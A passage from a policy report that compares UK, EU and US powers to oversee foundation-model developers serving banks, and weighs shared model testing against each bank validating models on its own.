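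The dispute over heavy rules also matters less for aggregation than for validation. Recording which model and version each of 300 applications uses might take an hour per application, or about 40 person-days, compared with 900 to validate them all. A supervisor could ask for those records, and for the total exposure to each model, without deciding how thoroughly a bank should test each application.

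## Can supervisors oversee the foundation model's developer directly?

Supervisors can directly oversee some of the companies that banks depend on, but lawmakers wrote those powers mostly for cloud and payment companies. By early December 2026 the UK had designated nine suppliers for direct oversight. They include Google, Microsoft and Amazon companies that sell foundation models alongside cloud services, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Even for a designated developer, the rules mainly cover whether the service keeps running, so they would do little for a bank whose shared model stays available but misreads negative numbers.

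### Why banks can't do this alone

A supervisor can tell a bank to manage its supplier. The bank can refuse to buy, but it can't force a developer to open a model for inspection, and threatening to leave achieves little if the other leading developers offer similar terms.

Banks also repeat one another's work. Suppose 300 banks use the same model, the developer changes it twice a year, and each bank spends 60 person-days assessing each version, as in the earlier example. Together they spend 36,000 person-days a year, the work of about 160 full-time staff, mostly on the same questions. A bank that finds a flaw has no duty to tell the others.

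Each bank also plans only for its own losses. It may have a second developer's model as a sensible standby without knowing that 200 other banks have chosen the same one and would all switch to it on the same day. A supervisor that collected every bank's plans could see this. It matters more as outside suppliers take over important work. Wraight reported that they already provide 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality AI systems.

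### The UK regime for critical third parties

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. It covers suppliers whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which suppliers to designate. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, the Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, but doesn't need one. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains that the criteria, set out in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act, cover the importance of the services and the number and type of firms that rely on them.

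In July 2026, the Treasury announced its first four designations, which were the UK or European cloud companies of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). Wraight (2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*) reported a second round on 17 November that added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The Treasury can designate as many suppliers as it likes but expects the number to stay small.

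The three regulators jointly oversee designated suppliers and can demand information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules. Suppliers must send them a self-assessment every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The rules published with the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) also provide for reports by outside experts. A supplier must also keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. That duty would help a bank with 200 applications on one model, but only once the developer has noticed the fault, and Anthropic was slow to notice its August 2025 faults.

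The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes the regulators' oversight as "limited to the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to UK financial firms, and it covers only services that matter to the whole financial system. Google sells its Gemini models through the cloud business that the Treasury designated, but the Treasury's announcement doesn't specify whether the covered services include AI models. Regulators might therefore oversee Google's data storage but not Gemini. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators can ask Amazon how it would restore the service after an outage, but Amazon can't explain why Claude misreads a set of accounts.

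The rules might indirectly cover some of the model's wrong answers. The Bank of England's *Critical third parties to the UK financial sector* (2024) sets out what regulators expect of designated suppliers, including a systematic way of managing changes to their services. Regulators could use this expectation to ask how a developer tests a new version and how much notice it gives. A flaw present in the weights from the start would be much harder to bring under the rules, because it involves neither a change nor a disruption.

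The regulators are accepting views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### The dispute over designating AI companies

Members of Parliament had pressed for faster action. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, the Treasury Committee, which scrutinizes the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused regulators of taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

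Deputy governor Sarah Breeden (not the writer on validation cited earlier) replied for the Bank on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she rejected the "wait and see" description and wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if the failure or disruption of its services would endanger financial stability. The evidence at the time suggested that financial firms weren't yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but she warned that the risk could grow quickly.

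Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible, expected "to make initial designation decisions this year" but didn't commit to including AI companies, as the committee had wanted her to. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia". The Treasury has since made designations in July and November, as promised. By December 2026 it had designated the cloud providers the committee asked for, but not the specialist AI developers.

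The case for designating one is stronger now than in April. Two months after Breeden's letter, a US directive made Anthropic withdraw two models from all its customers at once, which is the kind of shared disruption the regime is meant to address. Designation couldn't have prevented the withdrawal, because a British regulator has no power over a US export-control order. But designation might have given regulators a list of the affected banks and a tested plan for moving their work.

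Stress tests might produce more useful information than designation. Breeden wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and was studying whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell together. If regulators told every large bank to assume that one developer's models were unavailable for a week, they would learn how many banks had chosen the same backup. Regulators could do this without any new power over the developer.

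### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate critical technology suppliers. They consider how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do, which firms rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily those firms could replace it. Much of their evidence comes from the contract registers described earlier, which may show a cloud company or software vendor more prominently than the foundation model's developer.

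The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 suppliers, including Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing foundation models. They update the list yearly, but no version adding OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have come out by early December 2026.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can request documents, investigate and carry out inspections, including outside the EU under certain conditions. If a supplier doesn't cooperate, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a developer with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion, the maximum would be $1 million a day. But the authority's conclusions are only recommendations, which a supplier may decline to follow if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last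 resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

The Act comes slightly closer than the UK regime to covering the quality of a model's output. The lead authority assesses whether a supplier can ensure the "continuity, scalability and quality" of its services, and could argue that a model that often misreads accounts is a poor-quality service. But the Act is about managing technology risk and sets no standard for how accurate a credit memo should be.

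The European Commission has more direct access to models. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it, including its source code. It can do this to check compliance or to investigate serious risks to the public, such as threats to health, safety or fundamental rights. Ordinary lending mistakes are unlikely to qualify, so the Commission has little reason to test for what banks need to know.

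### US authority over bank service companies

Under the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when an outside company performs certain services for a bank, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work "to the same extent as if" the bank did it on its own premises. The regulator does not have to designate the company first. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

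On paper, this is the only one of the three powers that clearly covers the quality of the work. If examiners can criticize a bank's own staff for careless credit memos, they should be able to examine a supplier that writes them. But it is hard to decide which services the Act covers. It lists tasks such as posting checks and mailing statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions. Summarizing customer calls seems clerical enough to qualify. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model becomes a bank service because some of its customers are banks, and a developer could contest an examination of how it trained the model.

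The agencies already examine large technology suppliers together and pass the reports to client banks. They don't publish a full list of those suppliers, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have examined an AI developer. The credit union regulator has no comparable power. A council of US regulators can designate financial companies and payment or clearing systems as systemically important, but an AI developer is neither.

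US regulators don't seem eager to use the 1962 law this way. They left generative AI out of SR 26-2, and the OCC's framework directs examiners to look at how each bank uses AI. Regulators would be in an awkward position if they told the developer how to validate a language model when they haven't told banks.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | HM Treasury | The three European supervisory authorities | No designation; federal bank regulators choose whom to examine |
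| What they can demand | Information, self-assessments, expert reports, compliance with resilience rules | Documents, investigations and inspections; they can only recommend changes | Examination of services performed for banks |
| AI developers by early December 2026 | Google, Microsoft and Amazon cloud companies; no specialist developer | The same three groups on the first list; no specialist developer | Not public |
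| Wrong answers | Barely, perhaps through rules on managing changes | Possibly, through the "quality" of the service | Yes in principle, if the Act covers the service |

### What international bodies have proposed

Most proposals from bodies that monitor the whole financial system concern information and resilience. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, found in its October 2025 report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked consistent data. It suggested ways to track how far firms depend on AI suppliers and how easily they could replace them. According to Breeden, the board's priority for 2026 is sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. That work is aimed at the banks, so it wouldn't by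 itself give anyone access to a developer.

In July 2026, the Bank of England said that advanced AI had significantly increased risks to cyber security and operational resilience since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). The trade body UK Finance notes that the Bank included AI developers among the common suppliers whose failure could affect many firms, either through a successful attack or through the precautionary shutdown of a shared service. The Bank also expects important technology suppliers to be resilient even if the Treasury hasn't designated them. It has no direct authority over those companies, so in practice it has to work through the banks that buy from them.

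Economists advising the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, went further in December 2025. They suggested labels to show where financial products use AI, and "skin in the game" rules that would make AI providers bear some of the losses they cause. A developer's liability to a bank may currently be capped at one year's fees. Greater liability would give developers a reason to find flaws that no supervisor knows how to look for. It would probably also raise prices, and courts would have to decide how much of the loss on a bad loan was due to the model and how much to the bank's instructions.

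The ECB warned in 2024 that AI suppliers could become too big to fail if many financial firms relied on a few of them. Its special feature *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (Weistroffer, 2026), published on 18 November 2026, returns to the subject and covers the real economy as well as the financial industry.

None of these proposals would create a body to test foundation models for banks. The closest thing to a plan for dividing the work is the Shared Responsibility Model, which comes from a UK group of authorities and firms. Breeden says it sets a baseline for how AI providers and financial firms manage security risks between them. The Bank of England reports that members of its AI consortium also saw a need for a shared understanding of firms' relationships with AI suppliers. A similar agreement on validation could specify which tests the developer runs, which banks run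 jointly, and which each bank must run alone.

### The case for shared testing

The simplest argument for a common test body is that it would reduce the total work. In the example of 300 banks, suppose the body spent 600 person-days testing each version, ten times the 60 that each bank would spend testing alone. Each bank would then spend ten person-days working out which findings affected its own applications. With two versions a year, the total would fall from 36,000 person-days to 7,200, and the assessment would be much more thorough.

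A common body could also get better access. Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, which it could hardly do for 300 banks without risking its trade secrets and security. A developer would also find it harder to ignore a request from a body that represents hundreds of banks than from one regional bank. Antitrust law might limit joint bargaining over price, but banks would have a better case for jointly requesting error reports or six months' notice before the developer retires a version.

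European financial firms jointly audit large cloud providers through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse helped to start in 2017. Pooled audits suit questions that have the same answer for every customer, such as who can enter a data center or how a supplier restores lost data. For a foundation model, a joint team could examine how the developer tests a release, monitors for falling quality and stores customers' data, but it could not establish how accurate one bank's money-laundering reviews are.

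### Three objections

One danger of relying on a single tester is that every bank inherits its blind spots. Suppose a model always misreads an unusual layout found in one set of accounts in 1,000. A common body that tests 3,000 randomly chosen sets has a 95% chance of including at least one with that layout, while a bank that tests 300 has only a 26% chance. If 300 banks each test 300 sets, about 78 of them will find the flaw, and it is practically certain that at least one will. But those banks run 90,000 tests in total, 30 times as many as the common body. The more important difference appears if the common body takes its accounts from countries where nobody uses the layout. It will then miss the flaw however many it tests, and all 300 banks will be wrongly confident in the model.

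Banks could get most of both benefits by pooling their failures as well as their tests. In the example, 222 banks miss the flaw when they test alone, and they would learn about it only if the other 78 reported it. The common body could add each reported failure to its test set. Banks would have to remove customers' details before reporting. They might also hesitate to report mistakes that a supervisor could hold against them, so the scheme would need some protection for banks that report.

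Shared testing could also weaken responsibility at each bank. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors relied on high credit ratings for mortgage securities instead of studying the mortgages. The rating agencies had made similar mistakes about falling house prices, and the companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings. A test body paid by developers would have a similar conflict of interest. UK regulators have tried to avoid giving false comfort by stressing that designation isn't authorization and that banks remain responsible for their own suppliers. Supervisors who ran the tests themselves would also find it hard to criticize a bank for trusting the result.

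General tests also miss problems specific to particular uses, for the reasons given earlier. This matters most for certification, which reduces many findings to a pass or a fail. In 2020 the FDIC asked for comments on a voluntary scheme in which independent bodies would certify banks' models and technology suppliers against agreed standards, but this did not lead to a working scheme for foundation models. Existing certificates mostly cover how a company is run. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for reading accounts.

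A pass mark could increase concentration. If certification were expensive, only the largest developers might seek it, and banks would have a regulatory reason to choose the same few models. Developers might also train their models to do well on the test cases, so the certifying body would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

The objections are much weaker if the common body publishes failures instead of awarding certificates. It could report that a named version misread 4% of accounts with negative figures in parentheses, describe the instructions and documents it used, and withdraw the report when the developer changes the version. The 20-bank consortium in the earlier example could start this way without new legislation by testing through the same interface any customer uses. It would need the developer's cooperation or a supervisor's powers only to find out why the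 model made those mistakes.
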